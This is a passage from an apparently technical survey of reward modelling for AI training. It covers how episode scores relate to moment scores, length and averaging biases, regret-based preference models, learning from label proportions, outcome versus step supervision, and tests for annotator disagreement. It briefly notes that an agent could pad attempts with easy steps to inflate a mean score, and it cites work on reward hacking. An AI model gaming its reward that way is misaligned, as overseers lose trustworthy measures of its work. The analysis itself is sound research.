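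A broader dataset would reduce the error in this case. Suppose the annotator also scores two more episodes, one with a single moment of 2 and one with a 2 followed by a 5. Their peak-end scores are 2 and 5, so here the extra moment seems to be worth −3. A least-squares fit to all four episodes gives it −0.75, the average of +1.5 and −3. The sign is now right, but the learned penalty is still less than a sixth of the true one. The learned value depends on how often mild discomfort follows something worse in the data.

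A reward model that gives the whole episode one score would avoid this mistake, because it doesn't have to divide the score among moments. It would learn the annotator's scores of 8 and 6.5, but a system trained on those scores would still favor the episode with more discomfort. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1.5 means the annotator would choose the longer episode 82% of the time. Assuming that an episode's score is the sum of its moments' scores makes the problem worse, because it spreads the error to other episodes, including ones where nothing bad has happened yet.

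### Uneven quality

Even when an annotator weighs every moment equally, a developer can misjudge the user's satisfaction by averaging the quality of the moments first. Suppose a user's satisfaction with an answer is the square root of its quality. In one conversation every answer has a quality of 5, and in another the answers alternate between 1 and 9. Both have an average quality of 5, but the average satisfaction is 2.24 in the steady conversation and (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 in the uneven one, the same as in a steady conversation with a quality of 4.

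The difference of −0.24 is a Jensen gap, this time over moments instead of annotators. Its sign depends on the task. In a brainstorming session, one excellent idea may be worth more than several decent ones, so the curve would bend upward and the user would prefer uneven quality.

A reward model that scores each answer before adding the scores together can learn the curve and avoid this error. If it receives only the average quality, it can't distinguish the two conversations. In SeekJudge, the AI judge sorts each step into one of nine classes, and a human-written rubric turns the classes into scores. The averaging comes afterward, so the rubric determines how much worse a harmful step is than a merely useless one.

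### Longer and shorter episodes

Comparisons between clips of equal length don't show how length should affect the score, because they can't distinguish reward functions that differ only by a constant added at every moment. The constant raises both clips' sums equally, so the predicted choice between them stays the same. But Knox and colleagues point out that it can completely change what the trained system does. If each step toward a goal has a reward of -1, the best plan is to get there quickly, whereas with a reward of +1 per step, the best plan is to never arrive.

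In small simulated worlds where episodes could end early, Knox and colleagues found that the additive model performed extremely badly without a workaround. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from their tasks. For example, when a robot fell over, it received a penalty and the episode continued. They said they did this because an early ending gives away information about the task, but the change also keeps the unknown constant from mattering.

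Comparing episodes of different lengths would determine the constant if annotators summed the rewards of the steps. If they average instead, the comparisons introduce a new error. Five good steps and ten equally good steps have the same mean, so an averaging annotator is indifferent between them. A reward model fitted to sums can match this indifference only by giving a good step zero reward.

For an agent, the choice between sum, mean and minimum decides how much one mistake matters. Suppose a correct step scores +1 and a harmful step scores −1, and each attempt contains one harmful step:

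| Length of attempt | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 steps | 8 | 0.80 | −1 |
| 100 steps | 98 | 0.98 | −1 |

The sum rewards the agent for taking more steps. The mean hides the mistake among the correct steps, so an agent could improve its score by padding an attempt with easy steps. The SeekJudge reward uses a mean, but its attempt score also accounts for redundant steps, which may discourage padding. The minimum is suitable when a single error, such as deleting a user's files, ruins the result, but it doesn't distinguish one such error from ten.

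The training algorithm can add its own length effect. The original GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so each word of a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty than each word of a short one. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, credits the work on a variant called Dr. GRPO with finding and removing this bias.

Length also affects AI judges. Wan and colleagues gave a judge the one screenshot that settled whether an agent had succeeded, then added other screenshots from the same attempt. As they added more, the share of approved attempts that had really succeeded fell from 56% to 45%. Noise images that took up the same space did not have this effect, so the judge became more lenient when it saw more of what the agent had done.

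### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Annotators may also judge a clip by something other than its summed reward. In a task where each step has a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away, one clip might show two steps toward the goal and another two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the additive model predicts that annotators will be indifferent, but most people would probably prefer the clip that moves toward the goal.

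Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available. Let V be the highest total reward that anyone could still earn from a given situation. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

V starts at −5. After two steps toward the goal it is −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps away it is −7, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If choices follow the logistic function of the difference in regret, annotators choose the clip that moves toward the goal 98% of the time.

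When outcomes depend on luck, the regret model uses the expected result of each action instead of the actual one. Buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins, whereas the partial return would be higher for the buyer who wins.

To test which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers learned a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and ordinary moves cost a dollar or two. After practicing, each worker compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 workers.

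The regret model predicted these preferences with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, workers tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to near-perfect driving more often when there were fewer than about 100 preferences. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-perfect driving.

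This is good evidence that people consider more than the reward within a clip, but the game was unusually simple. The workers knew what everything was worth, and the van always moved as directed. The regret model also assumes that annotators can recognize a good decision, which is much harder when an agent is fixing unfamiliar software.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens if people judge by regret but the reward model is trained as if they judged by partial return. The model then learns a number for each action that is 0 for the best choice and negative for anything worse. In the example, a step toward the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2. These numbers favor the right actions as long as nothing changes. But if the goal moves, they still favor steps toward the old location, whereas a reward of −1 per step would remain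 correct.

Judging whole episodes avoids this problem when the episodes start and end in the same situation and actions have predictable results. The two V terms cancel because they are the same for both episodes, so the difference in regret is the difference in total reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* gives this as a reason for using whole trajectories. Developers therefore have to choose between short clips, which annotators may judge by where they lead, and long episodes, which are more prone to peak-end effects and make it harder to assign credit.

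### When the whole matters more than its parts

The episode score is sometimes a better guide than the scores of the moments, although we have so far treated the moment scores as the truth and the episode score as a distorted summary of them. A tutor who asks questions instead of giving answers may frustrate a student at every turn and still teach them more. An agent can fill in a long form perfectly and then fail to submit it, which makes the earlier steps useless. In both cases, adding up how good each moment seemed would misjudge the episode.

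Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, therefore learn to predict an episode's score from features of the whole trajectory, without assuming that it is a sum of scores for individual steps. Their method takes one score at the end of each episode, on a scale with several levels. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the average shortfall from the best achievable score shrinks toward zero as episodes accumulate. The best next action can depend on everything that has happened so far, which takes too much computation in long tasks, so in practice they propose restricting the system to strategies that consider only the current situation.

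Philosophers have debated a similar question about pain. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should prolong a painful procedure if patients will then judge it less bad overall. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments create no serious ethical dilemma.

Developers training a reward model should consider whether annotators would stand by their judgment after seeing all the moments clearly. In Liersch and McKenzie's study, people stopped neglecting duration once they saw a graph, so the neglect was probably a mistake they would want a developer to correct. But a student who remembers every frustrating turn and still rates the lesson highly hasn't made a mistake. If a developer replaced that rating with the sum of the ratings for each turn, the tutor would be trained to give away the answers.

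## Recovering moment-level rewards from episode scores

If an annotator's score for an episode is the sum of the rewards of its moments, a developer may be able to infer each moment's reward from the episode scores alone. People often combine moments in other ways, but the additive case shows what can be recovered when the rule for combining them is simple and known.

### When the parts can be solved for

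Take two types of moment, a and b. An episode with three a's and one b scores 5, and an episode with one a and three b's scores 7:

3a + b = 5

a + 3b = 7

The only solution is a = 1 and b = 2. Suppose instead that every episode contains two of each and scores 6. The scores then show only that a + b = 3. Both a = 1, b = 2 and a = 2, b = 1 fit, and no number of further episodes of this kind would settle which is right.

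The mix of moments therefore has to vary between episodes, in as many independent ways as there are types of moment. Goodman's regression needs the same kind of variation to estimate how groups vote. The mix also has to vary enough to outweigh random error. Suppose two episodes have 20 moments each, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If one episode has 15 a's and the other has 5, the estimated difference between a and b has a standard error of 0.14. If one has 11 and the other has 9, the standard error is 0.71.

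Both solutions give the right total while the mix of a's and b's stays the same, so not knowing the split does no harm until training changes the mix. A system trained with a = 1 and b = 2 will produce more b's, and one trained with the values swapped will produce more a's.

Moments rarely fit into distinct types, so a reward model computes each moment's reward from its features. Training then minimizes the squared difference between each episode's score and the sum of the rewards predicted for its moments. This can recover the true rewards only if no other reward function the model could learn gives every episode the same total as the true rewards do.

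### Fitting the total or the average

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem learning from label proportions, or more generally learning from aggregate observations. Items come in groups called bags, and each bag has one label. Online advertising is a common application because some browsers report how many purchases followed a batch of ad clicks, but not which clicks led to them.

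*A Universal Unbiased Method for Classification from Aggregate Observations* (Wei, Feng and colleagues, 2023) presents one method for several such problems. The bag's label can be the share of positive items, the maximum (whether any item is positive) or a comparison between items. The method assumes that the bag's label depends only on the items' labels, through a known function. It also assumes that the items in a bag are independent, which is doubtful for the moments of an episode, since each one leads to the next.

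There are two common ways to train on bag averages. The bag-level loss compares the bag's average label with the model's average prediction. The item-level loss gives every item the bag's average as its own label. In the example with scores of 5 and 7, the averages per moment are 1.25 and 1.75. Three of the four a's get a label of 1.25 and the other gets 1.75, so the item-level loss learns 1.375 for a:

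| Training method | Learned value of a | Learned value of b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bag-level loss | 1 | 2 |
| Item-level loss | 1.375 | 1.625 |

The item-level loss has shrunk the difference between a and b to a quarter of its true size. Write f for the model's predictions in a bag, f̄ for their average and ȳ for the bag's average label. Then

average of (f − ȳ)² = (f̄ − ȳ)² + variance of f within the bag

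The left side is the item-level loss, and the first term on the right is the bag-level loss. The item-level loss therefore adds a penalty for predicting that items in the same bag differ. *Learning from Aggregate responses* (Javanmard, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the item-level loss as a regularized form of the bag-level loss.

Such a penalty can help when there are few bags and the labels are noisy. *PriorBoost* (2024) notes that the item-level loss is also easier to use, because the bag-level loss requires all the items in a bag to be in the same training batch. According to *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning* (2024), the error bound for the item-level loss is lowest when the items in each bag have similar expected labels. The item-level loss should therefore suit an episode of steady quality much better than one with a single serious mistake.

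The bag-level loss has a weakness of its own when no model the developer can train is exactly right. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions*, prove that matching bag averages can then select a poor model. The reason is easiest to see with randomly formed bags of k items. If d is the model's error on one item, the expected bag-level loss multiplied by k is

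E[d²] + (k − 1)(E[d])²

The second term heavily penalizes errors that all go in the same direction. Suppose each moment is either good (1) or bad (0), and each bag contains 10 moments. A model that wrongly calls 10% of all moments good gets 0.10 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.19. A model that is wrong about 16%, half in each direction, gets 0.16, which is lower even though it makes more errors. Li and colleagues show that a debiased version of the loss avoids this problem, though the ordinary bag-level loss also did well in their experiments with images.

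A bag of any size provides roughly as much information as one labeled item. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick et al., 2026) proves that with m bags, the excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/m if the true model is among the candidates, and 1/√m otherwise. For some problems, no method can improve on the 1/m rate. By this measure, 100 episodes of 100 moments each provide about as much information as 100 labeled moments, not 10,000. These results again assume randomly formed bags, so they are only a rough guide for episodes.

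### Return redistribution and memory

Return redistribution divides an episode's score according to how the forecast of that score changes along the way. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, describes the best-known version, RUDDER. It trains a neural network to predict the final score from each partial episode, and a step's reward is the change in the prediction:

reward for step t = prediction after step t − prediction after step t − 1

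Suppose an agent is filling in a form, and the network's predictions of the episode's score after its four steps are 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 1. Each step's reward is the change in the prediction, starting from zero, so the rewards are 0.6, 0, −0.4 and 0.8. The third step, which deleted an entry, gets a penalty, and the fourth, which restored the entry and submitted the form, gets credit. The rewards add up to the last prediction, because every earlier prediction is added once and subtracted once. If the network predicts the scores of finished episodes accurately, this sum matches the real score.

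This gives the training algorithm earlier feedback, but it doesn't measure each moment's own value. If every episode contains two moments of type a and two of type b and scores 6, the network predicts 6 from the start, so the first moment gets all the credit, whether it is an a or a b.

The method also depends on how quickly the network learns. In Selvakumar's simulated watch-repair task, one decision at the start determined a result 50 steps later. Over 20 runs, RUDDER needed an average of 3,327 episodes to learn the task, while a method that tested which parts of the situation the agent's actions controlled needed 1,532. But the task had only a few variables, all visible, which makes such tests much easier than they would be in a conversation.

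Sometimes a moment's value depends on what came before. For example, a tutor's first clarifying question might be worth +2 and each later one −1, so that otherwise neutral episodes with one, two and three questions score 2, 1 and 0. If a model gives every question the same reward, the best fit to these scores is +0.29 per question, and training on that reward would encourage endless questions. A model that keeps count of earlier questions can learn the right values.

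*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) takes this approach, treating a trajectory as a bag and letting rewards depend on its history. Multiple-instance learning originally meant learning from bags labeled by whether they contain at least one positive item. Adding memory also makes it harder to determine how the score divides among moments, because a model that remembers the whole episode can fit the data perfectly by assigning the entire score to the last moment and zero to the rest. The moment rewards are meaningful only if the developer limits what the model can remember.

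### Outcome labels and step labels

Researchers who train reasoning models and agents distinguish outcome supervision, which gives one label to the whole attempt, from process supervision, which labels each step. Step labels cost far more to collect, but *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, they reduce the amount of data needed by at most a polynomial factor in the length of the episode.

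Their method fits step rewards to the episode totals by least squares, then passes them to any algorithm that needs step rewards. With n scored episodes of H steps, and totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the error in a new system's estimated average reward is at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. The true reward function must be one of the candidates, and an episode's score must be the sum of its step rewards.

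The coverage coefficient C measures how far the new system departs from the data. It is the largest ratio between how often the new system takes some action in some situation and how often that happens in the data. Suppose an agent chooses left or right at each of 20 steps, and its situation is just the step number. If the choices in the data are random and the new system always goes left, C is 2, but the new system's complete path is about a million times as common as in the data. Earlier analyses used the ratio for complete paths, which made outcome labels look far less useful.

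C is enough even though errors can cancel within an episode. For example, the learned rewards might be 1 too high before some situation and 1 too low after it, leaving the total correct. But if many routes lead into that situation and many lead out, the data combine different beginnings with different endings. The errors can cancel every time only if all the beginnings share one error and all the endings share the opposite one, in which case they also cancel in combinations that the data don't contain.

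This argument mostly fails for language models. When each token is an action, the situation is the entire text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C is then essentially as large as the ratio for complete paths. Their result is more useful for robots, whose current position can summarize the past. They also extend it to Bradley-Terry comparisons between episodes, but that bound grows exponentially with the range of possible total rewards because the logistic curve flattens out.

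Even in the favorable case, outcome labels can require more episodes than step labels. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the number of episodes needed grows with H⁴ for outcome labels and H³ for step labels, where H is the number of steps in an episode. Ignoring constants, a 50-step task could need 50 times as many episodes with outcome labels. The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid this increase in the worst case.

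Learning can take many more episodes if the score isn't a sum. Suppose an episode counts as a success only if all 20 steps are right, and each step has two options. Random choices succeed in about one episode in a million, and a failure gives almost no information about which step went wrong. Labels on each step would identify the right options after a few episodes. Ren and Xie prove that such tasks can require a number of episodes proportional to 2^H, where H is the number of steps, even when the developer knows the scoring rule.

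Learning from outcome labels can be hard even when episodes are short. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study agents that collect their own data. They find that when coverage is good, using outcome labels usually increases the number of episodes needed by only about a factor of H. But they construct two-step tasks in which outcome labels require exponentially more episodes as the number of reward features grows.

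A developer can also score parts of an episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides each episode into m equal segments. If the feedback is the sum of the rewards in each segment, using more segments barely helps. If the feedback is a yes-or-no answer whose probability follows the logistic function, the difficulty of learning depends on exp(H × r_max / 2m), where H is the number of steps in an episode and r_max is the largest reward for one step. When H × r_max is 12, this factor falls from about 403 for a whole episode to 4.5 for four segments. Shorter segments have smaller total rewards, which keeps the answers on the steep part of the logistic curve. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports the same contrast between the two kinds of feedback in simulations with 1 to 24 segments.

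### Experiments with language-model agents

The best-known experiment with human step labels used math problems, not agent tasks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that Lightman and colleagues had people check each reasoning step in a model's solutions, then trained a verifier on those labels. This verifier improved performance by about 8% compared with one trained on automatic checks of the final answer. Because the step labels came from people and the final-answer labels did not, the extra detail may not explain the whole gain.

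Recent experiments with agents isolate the comparison better, but they don't use human judgments. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps with an automatic check for success. Episode credit works as in GRPO, giving every step of an attempt the same credit. Step credit groups steps where the agent saw the same thing and compares how well the attempts went from there. Both use only the automatic rewards, so neither needs step labels.

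| Credit used in training | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| Episode only | 85.94% |
| Step only | 84.60% |
| Half of each | 93.05% |
| Mixture that varies by step | 96.88% |
| Same varying weights, shuffled among the steps of each attempt | 88.54% |

The varying mixture gives step credit more weight at steps where the model's response was more surprising than usual for that attempt. Shuffling the weights removed most of the gain, so it matters which steps get more weight.

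The difference between episode-only and step-only credit is too small to interpret. Each figure comes from one trained model tested three times on 128 tasks, so the sampling error is nearly 2 points. The much larger gain from combining the two is consistent with Jia and colleagues' suggestion that gaps between outcome and process supervision in practice probably come from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in outcome labels.

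*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) adds information about steps by having a language-model judge read a finished attempt, mark it against a list of criteria and cite the steps responsible for each verdict. A step's quality is the share of passes among the verdicts that cite it. Higher-quality steps get more of the credit when an attempt scores above average, and lower-quality steps get more of the blame when it scores below average. The attempt's total credit or blame stays the same. For example, if three equally long steps in an above-average attempt have qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0, their credits become 2, 1 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 1.

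Gandhi and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. They compared uniform credit with step credit, using either a fixed list of criteria or criteria that the judge wrote for each task during training. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

| Test | Fixed criteria, uniform credit | Fixed criteria, step credit | New criteria, uniform credit | New criteria, step credit |
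| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AppWorld, normal | 81.1 | 81.9 | 82.1 | 85.3 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 60.5 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 61.5 |
| Banking customer service | 19.4 | 18.7 | 19.7 | 20.4 |

Step credit improved results on all three tests with the new criteria but lowered two of the three with the fixed criteria. A likely explanation is that general criteria are harder to connect to particular steps. Wan and colleagues also found no benefit from giving each step its own score, so step credit seems to depend on how well the judge can identify the steps that mattered.

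Neither agent experiment shows how well human episode scores would work. ALFWorld's success check isn't affected by fatigue or a stronger memory of the ending, as human raters can be, and DRACO's judge is a language model. Elahi and colleagues tested their method for human episode scores only in simulated grid worlds.

### Adding a small sample of moment scores

A developer who can't afford to have people score every moment could collect many episode scores and a small random sample of moment scores. The reward model would then minimize

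Σ (episode score − sum of predicted rewards)² / σ_E² + Σ (moment score − predicted reward)² / σ_M²

where σ_E² and σ_M² are the variances of the random error in the two kinds of score. Dividing by them gives less weight to the noisier kind.

The moment scores supply the differences that the episode scores can't. Suppose 1,000 episodes each contain two a's and two b's, and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. Annotators also score 50 moments of each type, with a standard deviation of 1:

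| Data | Standard error of a + b | Standard error of a − b | Standard error of a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Episode scores only | 0.03 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Moment scores only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The episode scores make the estimate of the total very precise but don't improve the estimate of the difference between a and b, which is needed in training to choose between them. Halving the error in that difference would take four times as many moment scores. If the mix of moments varied between episodes, the episode scores would help estimate the difference too. Moment scores are therefore most valuable for types of moment that nearly always occur together.

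Comparisons between equally long clips leave a constant in the reward undetermined, and this constant affects whether a system prefers short or long episodes. The sample can also settle it. The developer needs to check that annotators use the same scale for moments and episodes, ideally by having the same people score some episodes both ways. Annotators should see the moments in context, since a clarifying question may be useful or annoying depending on what came before. Once training changes what the system does, the developer needs new samples, because the old ones may contain few of the moments that are now common.

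### When the rule is unknown

Every method that recovers the true moment rewards relies on knowing how the annotator combined the moments. Return to the scores of 5 and 7, and suppose the moments came in the order a, a, a, b in one episode and b, b, b, a in the other. Two annotators with different rules and opposite preferences would give the same scores:

| Annotator's rule | Value of a | Value of b | Score for a, a, a, b | Score for b, b, b, a |
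| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of all moments | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Average of the best and last moments | 7 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

A method that assumes scores are sums of moment rewards would conclude that b is better for both annotators. Episodes with the moments in other orders could distinguish these two rules, but not every possible rule. If the rule can be anything, it could be a list that gives a score for every sequence. Such a list fits any scores, whatever a and b are worth, so the scores can't be used to work out what the moments are worth. Return redistribution would still produce rewards that add up to each score, and a model with memory could still fit the scores, but neither would show which moments the annotator valued. Ren and Xie's theory covers some rules other than sums, but they list having to know the rule in advance as a limitation.

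A sample of moment scores can help developers choose between specific rules. If annotators score a at 7 and b at 3, summing predicts episode scores of 24 and 16, which are clearly wrong, while averaging the best and last moments predicts 5 and 7. This works only if the developer tries the right rule. It can't work if the episode score depends on something the moment scores leave out, such as whether a tutor's student passed the exam.

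## Tests for aggregation bias in a preference dataset

Scoring some moments separately helps a developer work out how annotators judged an episode. Similar checks can detect disagreement between annotators if the dataset records more than one anonymous vote per pair. Most of these checks look for conditions that make pooling unsafe rather than measure aggregation bias, because the bias depends on reward gaps that nobody observes directly.

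### Repeat answers

Asking people the same question twice can show whether a nearly even vote comes from indifference or from strong, opposite preferences. Let q be an annotator's probability of choosing A, and let p be the average of q over annotators. One person's two answers match with probability E[q² + (1 − q)²], and answers from two different people match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Subtracting gives

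self-agreement − agreement between annotators = 2(E[q²] − p²) = 2 Var(q)

In the group of 70 annotators with a gap of +1 and 30 with a gap of −4, annotators agree with themselves 71% of the time and with each other 50% of the time. If all 100 had a gap of +0.07, both figures would be 50%.

Both figures have to come from the same pairs, because easy pairs raise both. With 500 repeated answers, self-agreement has a standard error of about 2 points, which is small enough to detect the 21-point difference in the example but not a 3-point difference.

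For ratings, correlations can replace match rates. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five annotators each scored 60 images a second time. The correlation between an annotator's first and second scores averaged 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different annotators. Roughly 21% of the variation was therefore random error, 12% came from lasting differences between annotators, and 67% was shared.

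Memory can produce a false positive for heterogeneity. If everyone is indifferent but remembers and repeats a fifth of their earlier answers, self-agreement is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% instead of 50%. Someone who always picks the response on the left would also agree with themselves every time if the order stays the same. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a design that guards against both problems by showing annotators some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in the opposite order. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

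A long delay also gives people time to change their minds. If an annotator's probability of choosing A changes from q₁ to q₂, the difference in agreement becomes 2 Cov(q₁, q₂), which is smaller when opinions are unstable.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotators have no stable opinion to measure. They looked for cases where one person had scored very similar content twice on a 0–100 scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 candidate pairs (19.9%) from PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) from PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. One PRISM annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

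These percentages are uncertain. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had both the same prompt and the same response, and different responses may deserve different scores. In a robustness check with far more pairs at the same similarity threshold, the PRISM figure was 54.9%. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in meaning. For the other three, about 29% of annotators' scores differed by more than 15 points.

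Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated the filtering by drawing five annotators per prompt. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11. Drawing from a random half would probably flip some close votes too.

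This filter measures how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, relative to random sets of that person's ratings. It doesn't use repeat answers, so someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones on the same theme can look inconsistent. The less consistent half of raters also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so removing them makes the labels stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model, and it could replace one bias with another.

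Even a clean repeat-answer test can't distinguish a lasting preference from a lasting mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates item difficulty, an annotator's stable tendencies, and noise that changes from one occasion to the next. Its example of a stable tendency is an annotator without medical expertise who twice labels a true claim about vitamin D as false. The paper also offers a diagnostic for whether a task seems to have one correct answer for everyone or different answers for different people.

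A large difference between self-agreement and agreement between annotators also does not mean that pooling has reversed a ranking. Pooling gives the correct ranking in the earlier population split evenly between gaps of +1.79 and −2.79, yet self-agreement there exceeds agreement between annotators by 32 percentage points, more than in the 70/30 population.

### Disagreement that a model can predict

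If all disagreement came from carelessness that had nothing to do with the responses, no model could predict which new pairs would divide annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning partly to detect such patterns. From the predicted spread of rewards for each response, they calculate

r² = variance of the predicted means / (variance of the predicted means + average predicted variance)

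This is the share of the variation in reward that depends on the response itself. They calculated it for the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF, separately and together:

| Training labels | r², normal distribution | r², fixed set of reward levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the labels lowered r² in both versions of the model. This is an early result, and the two halves of the mixture came from different instructions, which are easier to detect than ordinary differences in taste. No fixed value of r² signals a problem, since r² was 0.53 for the mixture in one version and for harmlessness labels alone in the other.

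A low r² can also have causes other than disagreement. If the predicted means have a variance of 4 and the average predicted variance is 1, r² is 0.8. If the responses were closer in quality and the means had a variance of 1, r² would fall to 0.5 without any change in disagreement. Random error also adds to the predicted variance, because the model learns from anonymous votes.

Researchers have since tried to improve the variance estimates. Fang and colleagues found that the means and standard deviations predicted by a normal model were strongly correlated. Adding labels for two quality thresholds weakened the correlation, so without such labels the predicted standard deviation may partly repeat information about the mean.

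In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can identify pairs that split annotators. They used individual votes from HelpSteer2 and from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. Not counting cases where no annotator had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

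The researchers examined samples of these pairs by hand to find likely causes, and a pair could have several:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes look more like differences in taste or interpretation than carelessness. But the researchers inferred them from the text of about 50 pairs from each dataset and didn't ask the annotators to explain or repeat their choices.

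Reward models that give each response a single score did poorly on pairs that split annotators. For one model, trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings, the average gap between the two responses' rewards was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the average gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties.

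Zhang and colleagues then measured how well each model's predictions separated strongly split pairs from the rest. They used AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen split pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen other pair, so guessing gives 0.5. For single-score models, they treated a small reward gap as a sign of disagreement, and AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every vote instead of the majority label didn't help, even though a Bradley-Terry model should in theory then learn a small gap for a split pair. Their best distributional models reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, which is better than guessing but too weak to identify individual split pairs reliably.

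AI judges have the same weakness. A language-model judge picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators were split and on 73% of the pairs where they agreed.

Being able to predict which pairs will split annotators doesn't prove that their preferences differ, because close calls are predictable too. If four annotators are all nearly indifferent, their votes split about 87% of the time. If the dataset identifies annotators, a stronger test is to subtract each pair's average vote from the individual votes and check whether the same person's remainders are correlated across pairs. For example, someone who favors the shorter response against the majority on one pair may do so on others. The test needs no repeated questions, so annotators' memory of earlier answers can't cause a false positive, but it detects only preferences that carry over from one pair to another.

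### Refitting with different weights

If all annotators have the same rewards and the Bradley-Terry model is correct, changing how much each pair counts should change the fitted rewards only through sampling error. When annotators differ, the fitted rewards can depend on the mix of pairs, as they did for a fifth of the questions in Shirali and colleagues' study of Pew surveys.

The test refits the reward model with more weight on some kinds of pairs, such as those that include a refusal or a very long answer. In the earlier example with a baseline response, B narrowly leads A when all three comparisons count equally. If direct comparisons between A and B get a tenth of the weight, A moves into first place, with a fitted reward of 0.87 to B's 0.72.

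A developer can repeat both fits on many random resamples of the data to judge whether a change is larger than sampling error. Very uneven weights make this harder because they make the estimates noisier. If a tenth of the comparisons get ten times the weight of the others, the estimates are about as noisy as if the dataset were a third of its size.

How randomly people answer can also affect how responses are ranked. In an example with two groups and three responses, Shirali and colleagues made everyone's choices noisier by halving the effect of each reward gap. This reversed the order of the top two responses under DPO, although the mean rewards stayed the same. A developer could therefore compare fits on data from careful and hurried sessions, if both contain similar prompts.

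A change in the ranking doesn't prove that annotators differ, because a reward model that is too simple also has to compromise between pairs. A stable ranking doesn't rule out aggregation bias either, because with only two responses, as in the 70/30 population, the fitted gap is the same whatever weight the pair gets. In the many datasets with only two responses per prompt, reweighting can reveal a conflict only through features that different prompts share, such as length.

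### Accuracy and calibration for each annotator

Developers often test a reward model against the majority's choice, which hides disagreement in the test data as well as in the training data. For the 70 and 30 annotators, a model that chooses A gets very different scores depending on the comparison:

| Compared with | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The majority's choice | 100% |
| Each annotator's preferred response | 70% |
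| Individual votes | 52% |
| Votes by the 30 | 2% |

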